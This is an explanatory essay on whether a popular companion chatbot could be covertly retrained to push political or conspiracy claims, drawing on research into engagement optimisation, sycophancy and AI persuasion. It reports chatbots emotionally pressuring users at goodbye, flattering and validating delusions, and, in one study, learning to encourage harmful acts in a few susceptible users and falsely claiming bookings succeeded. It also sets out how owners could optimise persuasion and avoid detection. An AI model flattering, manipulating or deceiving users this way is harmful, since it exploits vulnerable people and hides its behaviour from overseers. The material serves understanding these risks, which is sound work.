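# Could a popular chatbot be retrained to spread political and conspiracy claims?

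## What is the scenario, and what would have to be true for it to happen?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Popular chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. The company that runs a chatbot decides how it behaves. Many people use chatbots for work or study. Others talk to companion chatbots, which companies present as a friend, partner or character.

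Suppose that a free companion app has three million daily users. Years of training have made it good at keeping conversations going. It mentions a user's sister by name, for example, and asks how the job interview went. Then the company runs short of money and sells the app. The new owner supports a political cause and has engineers retrain the chatbot to favour that cause slightly whenever talk turns to the news. The chatbot keeps its name, its voice and its questions about the interview, and nobody tells the users about the retraining.

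In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that as people come to rely on AI tools to learn, write and diagnose disease, the companies behind the tools gain control over more of society, and everyone else is exposed to those companies' incentives. The retrained companion is a narrow case of this concern. Whether it could do serious harm depends first on what an owner can change.

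### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

Engineers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a vast amount of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, such as a physics lecture, a party manifesto or a rant about faked moon landings. Pretraining usually takes months and a great deal of computing power, but a new owner would not need to repeat it.

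Post-training is further training of the finished model to change how it behaves, and it turns a predictor of text into something with a steady manner. Engineers often start with example conversations for the model to imitate. They then use a reward model, a second model that scores replies by how well they serve a chosen goal. One way to build it is to show people pairs of replies, record which reply they prefer, and fit the reward model so that preferred replies get higher scores. The chatbot then writes a large number of replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot's parameters towards the kind that score well. In a common version, training maximises

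average reward − β × distance from the starting model

where the distance measures how far the chatbot's choice of words has moved, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against it. The penalty matters for the story of the companion app, because it lets an owner push replies in a chosen direction while much of the old manner survives. The procedure is also the same whatever the reward stands for. A high score can mean a helpful answer, a longer conversation or a kind word for a party.

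A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the operator, usually unseen by the user, that the software places in front of every conversation. Changing it requires no training. An operator can rewrite it in minutes, and the new text applies to conversations that begin afterwards. The operator can just as quickly change a filter on the chatbot's output or the list of sources that its search tool consults. New example conversations or a new reward model, by contrast, require a training run, with data, computing time, skilled staff and tests to find out what else has changed. The advantage for the owner is that the resulting behaviour is stored in the model's parameters and doesn't depend on an instruction that somebody might extract and publish.

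### Barnes's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, briefly sketched the scenario in *Persuasion Tools* (2020). He imagined chatbots with millions of daily users that were optimised for engagement, then retrained to persuade people that certain conspiracy theories are false or that certain governments are good. He expected persuasion technology to improve slowly and defences to improve with it, so that public reasoning would get worse but not collapse.

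A year later, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes gave the fuller account in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. Her central argument is that machine learning does best on tasks where attempts are short and feedback is quick and plentiful, and that both engagement and persuasion fit that description. A company can show two versions of a message to different groups and compare the results, or it can pay people to chat with the system and then report their opinions. Barnes calculates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats. Teaching a model to explain things correctly is slower than teaching it to persuade, because an expert has to check whether each explanation is right, whereas people can simply be asked whether they were persuaded.

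She acknowledges that what people say straight after a chat may differ from what they believe next month, or from what they do. She thinks follow-up surveys and long-run data on users could fill some of the gap. Kokotajlo gives the difficulty more weight. In an interview with Clara Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he called it a substantial technical problem to measure whether a user is being influenced and to use that measurement as a training signal. Collier added that the measurement is especially hard on the timescales such training needs. The feedback argument is therefore much stronger for engagement than for persuasion. A company can calculate retention, the share of users who come back after a set period, from its own records, but those records don't show whether anyone changed their vote.

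Barnes offers a test for "moderately competent persuasion" by a companion. A persona is built for one particular person, who can talk to it freely. To pass, the system must have about a 50% chance that, after some months, the person has formed an emotional bond with it and wants to continue. The persona must also affect the person's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and the controller must be able to choose those opinions freely. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, describe what this might look like. After a televised debate, a virtual partner asks its user what she thought of it, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate's competence, in words tailored to her.

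Barnes gave a 30% chance that such a companion would be technically possible at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods. After that point, she thought persuasion would be a side issue. She gave a 15% chance of meeting a harder standard, under which a person comes to trust the AI above all other sources of information. She assumed about $100 million of dedicated effort and called her numbers "very made-up".

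Barnes gives substantial reasons to doubt that people are easy to persuade. People who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly over human evolution, so few easy tricks should be left to find. Political canvassing seems to do little. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the Republicans and the Democrats, in either direction, from 2011 to 2017. When studies do find that propaganda works, the effects she cites are around one or two percentage points of vote share. But most of those attempts gave each person a few minutes of attention, and a chatbot companion can give far more. Barnes thinks the companion's influence is more like a spouse's than a leaflet's, though she admits that good data on how far spouses change each other's views are hard to get. Her case rests more on that comparison than on any experiment.

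She then imagines what might happen over five and ten years. In the pessimistic version, companions are free, and marketers pay companies to have their companions promote products and brands. Authoritarian states get technology companies to research how companions can instil approved views by playing the companies off against each other. Her modest precedent for state pressure is that two chatbots in China, XiaoBing and BabyQ, went offline for changes in 2017 after criticising the Communist Party. Her central forecast is milder. States find it hard to make companies do this research, and small groups with money or technical skill use tuned chatbots to start cults, some built around conspiracy theories and fake cures. Within ten years, 1% of people have given money to such a cult or regularly chat with its AI. Governments ban chatbots that promote conspiracy theories and shut down the large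 ones, which feeds further conspiracy theories.

Barnes judged the whole threat to be perhaps a tenth the size of standard alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and end up taking power from people. She was comparing dangers to humanity's survival and long-run future. A retrained chatbot could swing an election or wreck a vaccination campaign while adding very little to those dangers, so people worried about elections or vaccines have little reason to be reassured by her estimate.

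### The reply, and the forecasts that have come due

A long reply beneath Barnes's post, apparently Kokotajlo's, accepts most of it but objects to its emphasis on exotic technology. He imagines a world where AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper, because one censor with good software can do the work of hundreds. Journalists, speechwriters and official propagandists also use AI tools to produce material that shifts opinion twice as much as similar material did in 2020. Nobody in this world has a charming AI companion, but he still considers it very dangerous because the ideologies with the best tools would spread at the expense of the rest and grow more dogmatic. If he is right, showing that companions persuade poorly would rule out only one route to effective AI propaganda.

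The reply set its scenario in 2026. Kokotajlo has since told Collier that he "basically missed" on AI propaganda, which arrived on a smaller scale than he had feared. He also said that his uncertainty remains huge, since those who run covert campaigns don't publish their results. The effect could be as large as he forecast without anyone having noticed, or it could be negligible. He also forecast that the internet would split into separate partisan systems, which everyone would have noticed, and this did not happen. That is evidence against a highly visible version of the scenario, but much weaker evidence against a covert one.

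Barnes wrote in late 2021, so her five-year forecasts can now be partly checked. She was right that companies would work to keep users attached. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes a working paper, co-authored by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, on what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. Many responded with emotionally manipulative messages, and users' activity after the goodbye rose by as much as 14 times. Two of the firms studied, Chai and Replika, have millions of active users. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude might also produce manipulative patterns, and 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots* covers work on this at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. State research programmes inside companies are much harder to check, because they would leave little public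 trace. The cults are part of her ten-year forecast, which runs to 2031.

### Six conditions

For the sale of the companion app to end in serious harm, all of the following must hold.

1. The chatbot has a large audience.
2. Whoever controls it is willing to use it this way.
3. The retraining works, meaning that it changes what the chatbot says on the chosen subject and leaves the rest fit to use.
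4. The users stay.
5. Their beliefs change, and the change lasts.
6. Nobody detects the change and halts it in time.

If the six conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, all six would hold about 26% of the time. But they affect one another. A chatbot that campaigns hard might change more minds per conversation, but it would also drive users away and attract journalists. Kokotajlo made this point to Collier about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. He thought its talk of "white genocide" was a clumsy failure, and said that anyone who seriously wanted to win votes would train in "a very slight tilt". A slight tilt makes it easier to keep users and avoid notice, but it also makes a large change in belief less likely and gives the owner a weaker signal to train on.

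Two of the conditions, keeping users and persuading them, reinforce each other. Barnes points out that a persuader only needs people to trust it as a source of advice and come back before the effect wears off, so it need not change anyone's mind for good in a single sitting. A chatbot that retains its users can therefore rely on persuasion that fades, provided it keeps repeating the message.

Her distinction between kinds of belief also bears on the fifth condition. Some people profess a conspiracy theory mainly to show which group they belong to, and others act on it. She suspects the first kind of belief is easier to shift and matters less, though when many people repeat a claim for show, some people will take it seriously. A survey that records agreement may not show which kind of belief a respondent holds.

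### Deliberate retraining, changed instructions and drift

In the story of the app, the owner deliberately retrains the chatbot by picking a goal, collecting data and paying for a training run. The most ambitious form of this appears in Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a fictional history of the years to come, in which companies reward chatbots partly for persuading users to adopt "better views". A less ambitious owner could train the chatbot to speak well of the cause without measuring its effect on users. This is much easier, but it might not convince anyone.

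One employee with the right access could quietly change a chatbot's instructions in an evening by writing a new system prompt. This costs little, requires no skill in machine learning, and leaves the underlying trained model unchanged. A Chinese developer described something similar to Collier, saying that the party line in Chinese chatbots is a crude outer layer over models that reflect much the same training data as any others. Someone could remove the new prompt just as quickly, so the harm depends heavily on how soon anyone notices.

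A chatbot could drift into spreading political and conspiracy claims without anyone intending it. A company trains its chatbot on what users like, and users like to hear that they are right. Barnes expected assistants trained this way to learn to give strong arguments for whatever the user already believes and weak versions of the opposing case. Companies quickly correct the crude side effects of engagement training. In Kokotajlo's story, engineers reward long conversations, find the chatbot blatantly stalling, and fix the reward. Flattery is harder to catch because users don't complain about it. A chatbot can also persuade people without being designed to. Burtell and Woodside give the example of the engineer Blake Lemoine, who became convinced in 2022 that Google's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google did not intend this.

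Drift does not require a willing controller, and it involves no plot that an insider could leak. But it would be a poor way to win people over to one party, because it moves each user further in the direction they already leaned.

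## How is a chatbot made engaging, and does that alone distort what it says?

To make a chatbot more engaging, a company needs a record of what users do after each reply and a way to favour the kinds of reply that keep them chatting. Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, published a detailed account of such a system in 2023. Its language models were tiny by today's standards, but the company tested them on live users and reported the results.

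### How Chai picked its replies

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started from GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters. They trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so they labelled replies automatically from users' behaviour in 50 million partial conversations. A reply counted as engaging if the user went on writing, and as a failure if the user pressed the button to request a different one. Chai also collected star ratings, but users had given 84% of rated messages the maximum of four stars, and training on the ratings helped less.

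The engineers then trained a reward model on these labels. This was a small language model that took in the latest part of a conversation and estimated the probability that a given reply would engage the user. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the software sent the one with the highest score. If x is the conversation so far and y is a candidate reply, the rule is

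send the reply y that maximises r(x, y)

where r is the reward model's score. Engineers call this best-of-N selection, with N standing for the number of drafts. It leaves the chatbot's parameters alone, so a company can attach a new reward model to a finished chatbot. Chai's reward model also lengthened conversations when the engineers attached it to a chatbot that others had fine-tuned.

Suppose a user writes that the council must be hiding something about the tap water, and the chatbot drafts three replies. Each reply's score is the estimated chance that the user will write again without asking for a different reply. The scores in this example are invented.

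| Candidate reply | Score |
|---|---|
| The council publishes its test results every month. Shall we look at them? | 0.58 |
| You're right, and you've noticed what everyone else missed. | 0.74 |
| Hiding something? Tell me what you've seen. | 0.81 |

The software sends the reply that scored 0.81. That reply asserts nothing, but it keeps the conversation on the suspicion. If the chatbot hadn't happened to draft it, the software would have sent the flattering reply, which endorses the suspicion outright. The score doesn't measure whether the water is safe.

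To test the system, the engineers divided new users into groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for thirty days. With the best reward model, retention on the thirtieth day was 30.3% higher than with the plain chatbot. This gain is relative, so if 10 in every 100 users returned to the plain chatbot, about 13 would return with the reward model. Irvine and colleagues also report in their summary that conversation length rose by up to 70%, though the largest gain in their detailed results is about 54%.

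Larger gains in conversation length did not always bring larger gains in retention. A reward model trained only on whether users kept writing lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%, while one trained only on requests for a different reply lengthened conversations by just 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has good reason to train on those requests, which are nearly a direct measure of users' displeasure.

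Each tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which favours an app that already has a large audience. But Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether the chosen replies were true or agreed with the user. Their tests are good evidence that selecting replies by user behaviour keeps users, but they don't show whether it affects what a chatbot says about politics or conspiracy theories.

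### What companions do at goodbye

A system that selects for engagement might come to play on users' feelings. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a study covered by Harvard Gazette, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had the language model GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular companion apps, ending each one with a goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user there. Some expressed hurt, some hinted at something left to say, and some described physically holding the user back. The rate among these five ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a well-being app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

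An audit of replies can't show whether a company trained this behaviour in, wrote it into a system prompt or inherited it from fiction in the training data. Chai's low rate suggests that optimising a chatbot for engagement doesn't necessarily make it cling to users, although Chai's system may have changed in the two years after its engineers described it.

The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a purpose-built companion for fifteen minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies at random. After a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The large multiples reported in the press therefore amount to less than a minute and a half of extra conversation. People stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment, and more forceful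 replies drew extra messages partly by making them angry. The researchers examined 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three-quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving.

In a further experiment, people read one of these replies and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to abandon the app. A reply in which the companion grabs the user's arm scored 74, and a neutral goodbye scored 46. The promise of one more thing scored 43, not statistically different from the neutral goodbye. If such ratings predict what people do, a company that selects replies by retention will tend to drop the arm-grabbing reply and keep the subtler promise of one more thing.

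### From pleasing users to agreeing with them

These farewells distort a chatbot's manner, but they make no claims about the world. What a chatbot claims can change when users reward agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when that happens. They start from the training objective given earlier, with its penalty weight β. With the standard measure of distance, it has an exact solution:

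new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Training multiplies the probability of every reply by a weight that grows with its reward. Agreement with a false belief therefore becomes more common exactly when the agreeing replies have a higher average weight than the correcting ones. If training changes the chatbot only slightly, the kind of reply with the higher average reward becomes more common. If training changes it a lot, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can make agreement more common even when corrections have the higher average reward.

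Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, and its effect can be large. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's drafts agree with a user's false belief, and those drafts always outscore the others. Choosing the best of four drafts raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), because the user receives agreement unless all four drafts disagree. If the disagreeing drafts always scored higher instead, the rate would fall to 0.16% (0.2⁴). Selection cannot produce agreement if the chatbot never drafts an agreeing reply.

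So optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement that is already in the reward scores and comes from the people who supplied the feedback. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoured agreement on a nontrivial share of prompts, and that this bias predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour changed.

Something similar probably happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had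 been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. It reported no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. Employees told the New York Times that users were more likely to come back daily to this version, known internally as HH. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep the conversation going, according to the same investigation, which also appeared in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. If the employees are right, retention and sycophancy rose together in a real product. But the update included so many changes that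 nobody can say whether either caused the other.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. Late that Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, and to announce even subtle changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

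The withdrawn update was only part of the problem. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another copy of the investigation, reports that one of the first warning signs came in March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. The commercial pressure also continued. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

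Users are a weak check on flattery. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily spotted invasions of privacy, false claims of authority and agreement without grounds, but they often missed flattery and politeness or accepted them as normal for a chatbot. The study is too small to show how common this is, but it suggests why thumbs-down ratings alone wouldn't correct flattery.

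### A chatbot that misbehaves with only a few users

OpenAI could see that its model had changed because the flattery reached everyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a change that would be harder to notice. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model that its makers had trained to be safe, and had it talk to simulated users played by other language models. They retrained it on those users' approval and disapproval, then repeated the cycle. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging theft and drug use when users wanted to hear that, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

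In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning that they gave positive feedback when the chatbot supported their harmful wishes. The trained chatbot encouraged those users and gave the others appropriate advice. A simplified calculation shows why. If susceptible users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of good advice, a chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets approval from 98% of users, one that encourages everyone gets it from 2%, and one that tells the two groups apart gets it from all of them. In the main experiment, the background information described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that description.

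Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language barely detected the change, and missed it entirely when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to change the behaviour in the therapy conversations. Filtering the training data with another model worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then began talking users out of booking.

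In political conversations, the chatbot inferred each user's opinion from the wording of the question. Training made it agree strongly with that opinion, whichever side the user was on and however extreme the opinion was.

In one exception to this pattern of agreement, simulated users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave better feedback. Feedback training taught the chatbot to influence users' choices by leaving out the risks, and more users went ahead. By analogy, if conspiracy believers were more loyal users than other people, a chatbot might learn to turn users into believers. Williams and colleagues concede that the experiment's set-up was unrealistic, and when they trained over as many as ten steps of conversation instead of one or two, they saw no significant increase in harm. They attribute this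 to unstable training, so better methods might give a different result.

No real people took part in these experiments. The results show that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users if that group's feedback rewards harmful replies, but they don't measure how many real users give such feedback.

### When the audience is a crowd

A private chatbot can tell each user something different, whereas a public message has to appeal to many people at once. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models under this pressure for broad appeal. The title refers to competitors gaining an advantage by giving up something everyone values, in this case honesty.

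The researchers used two open-weight models with eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles, and were instructed to stay faithful to the source. Each time, twenty simulated readers chose between two versions, and the researchers trained the model on the one the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. A smaller version of GPT-4o played the readers as characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

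With these readers, the trained models won at most 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of misconduct, and the table gives the percentage it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| What GPT-4o flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
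| Campaign statements: populist language | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Campaign statements: "disinformation" | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media posts: "disinformation" | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media posts: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

El and Zou's headline result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. "Disinformation" is also too strong a word, because the check only looked for numbers and statistics that were missing from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80, which is a real error but far from a conspiracy theory.

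When El and Zou described the readers only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, populist language still rose by an average of 19.3% over its starting level, but the frequency of invented numbers in campaign statements did not change on average. To measure populism, they checked for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". In one case, the untrained model had called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, and the trained model attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Training made the statement more hostile to the candidate's opponents without changing which candidate it supported. The task had fixed that in advance, so the experiment can't show whether pressure from an audience would pull a neutral chatbot towards a party.

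Only the sales result was checked on people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. Nobody tested whether the campaign statements persuaded real voters or the posts earned real likes. El and Zou point out that real readers have outside knowledge and may penalise made-up claims, which could weaken the effect.

### How much of the agreement comes from user feedback?

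Two studies from late 2026 complicate the idea that user feedback makes chatbots sycophantic. One of them, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. On average, the models were already as sycophantic as their final versions after learning to imitate example conversations, before any training on preferences. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

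Their results on opinions, including political ones, fit the older explanation a little better. OLMo 3 sided with the user's stated view 79.6% of the time after the imitation stage and 93.5% of the time in its final version. Tülu 3 rose from 84.8% to 93.5%, and the third model hardly changed. Most of Tülu's rise came during preference training, but most of OLMo's came later, in a stage that rewards answers a computer can check. The preference data for these models recorded which of two replies was better, not whether users came back, so the results don't rule out that a system like Chai's distorts what a chatbot says. They do suggest that a new owner would find that even a chatbot with no engagement training often agrees with its users.

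*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large datasets in which people chose between replies. They chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Often the user had been right, so agreeing was appropriate. But on false claims about morals or relationships, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on replies. In a dataset built to capture diverse values, annotators from five countries chose the less agreeable reply slightly more often. Companion app users probably resemble the Chatbot Arena voters more than the annotators.

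Personalisation had the largest effect in the study. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A companion chatbot that remembers its user's sister and job interview uses much the same kind of information.

A chatbot can be pleasant to talk to without always agreeing with the user. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, found a simple way to make a model considerably more receptive to users' views without making it defer to them more. A company could therefore keep much of the warmth and drop the flattery. But users might not stay as long without the flattery, in which case a company that optimises for retention would keep it.

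### Does it lead to conspiracy theories or to a party?

Engagement training by itself mainly leads a chatbot to agree with each user, which can be enough to harm someone who already suspects a conspiracy. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' well-being, describes how emotional support can turn into endorsement. Frightened users told a chatbot what they thought was happening to them, and it kept affirming their interpretation when it could have offered an ordinary explanation. After the chatbot confirms a theory, the user returns with a bolder version. Because users bring different theories, their delusions have little in common.

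Promoting one party is harder to reconcile with engagement, because it annoys users who support another. Suppose a reply scores 0.8 for engagement when it fits the user's politics and 0.5 when it doesn't, and users are evenly split between two parties. A chatbot that mirrors each user averages 0.8, while one that always favours the same party averages 0.65. Training for engagement alone would push the second chatbot back towards mirroring. If 90% of users already support the favoured party, the average only falls to 0.77, but there are few users left to persuade. An owner who wants to persuade people who disagree has to add that goal to the reward and accept that some of them will leave.

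## What does it take to turn a chatbot into a persuader?

An owner who wants to change users' opinions can keep Chai's method of choosing among drafts and change only what the reward model's score estimates. If x is again the conversation so far and y a candidate reply, then

for engagement, r(x, y) = the estimated chance that the user writes again

for persuasion, r(x, y) = the estimated change in the user's opinion

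The second reward model has to learn from records of people changing their minds, and a chatbot company doesn't normally keep any.

### Why opinions are harder to record than conversations

Chai could label its conversations automatically from what each user did next, but labeling a conversation for persuasion requires asking the user's opinion before and after it. It also requires a comparison group, because people's answers shift between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

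The final answer covers the whole conversation. If someone moves ten points over seven exchanges, nothing in the data shows which reply was responsible, so the reward model has to infer it from thousands of other conversations. People's answers are noisy as well. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025, collected before-and-after ratings on a 0 to 100 scale from tens of thousands of people. Their margins of error imply that final ratings scatter by about 15 points, even after allowing for where each person started. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two versions of a chatbot, each version then needs about

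16 × 15² / d²

users. A difference of 2.3 points takes about 700 users per version, and a difference of half a point takes about 14,000. The "very slight tilt" that Kokotajlo thought a careful owner would choose is therefore much harder to measure and improve than a blatant campaign. An app with three million users has enough people, but they would have to answer political surveys, and some would guess why.

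The chosen subject may also come up too rarely to generate much data. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) told an assistant to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks, basic income had not come up in any conversation with 40% of those users.

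Money is a smaller obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations. At the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed, that many ten-minute chats would cost less than $200,000. The resulting data are sensitive, though. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) withheld all but a few transcripts under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They say the transcripts often contain personal data and, combined with the persuasion results, could be used to train persuasive models.

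Simulated people would be even cheaper. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a way to train a model against a simulated listener whose belief the software can read throughout the conversation, so training doesn't rely on a single final answer. The trained models persuaded the simulated listeners better than models trained only on the outcome. Real people may respond differently. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), ordinary language models playing the listener scored 64 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference. A listener with an explicit model of how beliefs change scored 81, so better simulations may reduce this problem.

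### The British experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three survey experiments with adults in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025. They report 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different individuals. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position, held a typed conversation with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for that position, and then rated their agreement again. The 707 positions covered subjects such as health care, immigration and taxation, and were balanced between left-wing and right-wing views. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, and the software ended the conversation after ten. On average, they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

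The control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If people who talked to the chatbot average 69 and the control group averages 60, the effect is 9 points. Many small shifts in opinion can produce that result, so it doesn't mean that nine people in a hundred switched sides. To test one version of a chatbot against another, the researchers directly compared the groups that had talked to each version.

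Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking with it. The message moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved opinion by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did. So a short text had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, at least on the same day.

### Comparing the levers

In the study's headline results, post-training increased the persuasive effect by up to 51% and prompting increased it by 27%. These are relative increases, not percentages of people persuaded. The 51% comes from one small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points when a reward model chose its replies. The 27% is the difference between a basic prompt that only asked the model to be persuasive (8.34 points) and one that asked for facts and evidence (10.60 points). The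 table compares these methods on the same scale.

| Lever | Gain in points | Effect without it | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.04 | 5.93 | 51% |
| Reward model, both Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 | 6% |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.26 | 8.34 | 27% |
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.59 | 10.6 | 15% |
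| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 | 5% |

The row for computing power is extrapolated from a trend across models, and that trend was clear only among models the researchers had post-trained in the same way. Among commercial models, size predicted little about persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier version that the researchers believe is the same size. That difference is larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI's post-training probably explains it, but the company has not published enough about that training for outsiders to say what made the later version more persuasive.

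Personalisation had surprisingly little effect on persuasion. The researchers gave models a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some conditions also their age, gender, ideology and party. They added this information to the prompt, used it in training or gave it to the reward model, and each method gained less than a full point. A companion chatbot may have far more information about its user than a survey profile contains, so the result counts more against tailoring arguments to a brief profile than against personalisation built up over a long relationship.

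The prompt results are a more direct warning to the owner of a companion app. One prompt told the model to draw out the user's views and listen before arguing, which campaigners call deep canvassing. This is closer to how a companion usually talks than reciting statistics is, but it was 1.5 points less persuasive than the basic prompt. Storytelling made no measurable difference. However, these were single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, and listening may take longer to work.

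### Why choosing replies beat imitating them

The researchers tried two kinds of post-training on the Llama models. In the first, they fine-tuned the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero. In the second, they left the chatbot's parameters unchanged and used a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve drafts at every turn. This produced the gain of 2.32 points. Combining the two methods brought no detectable extra benefit.

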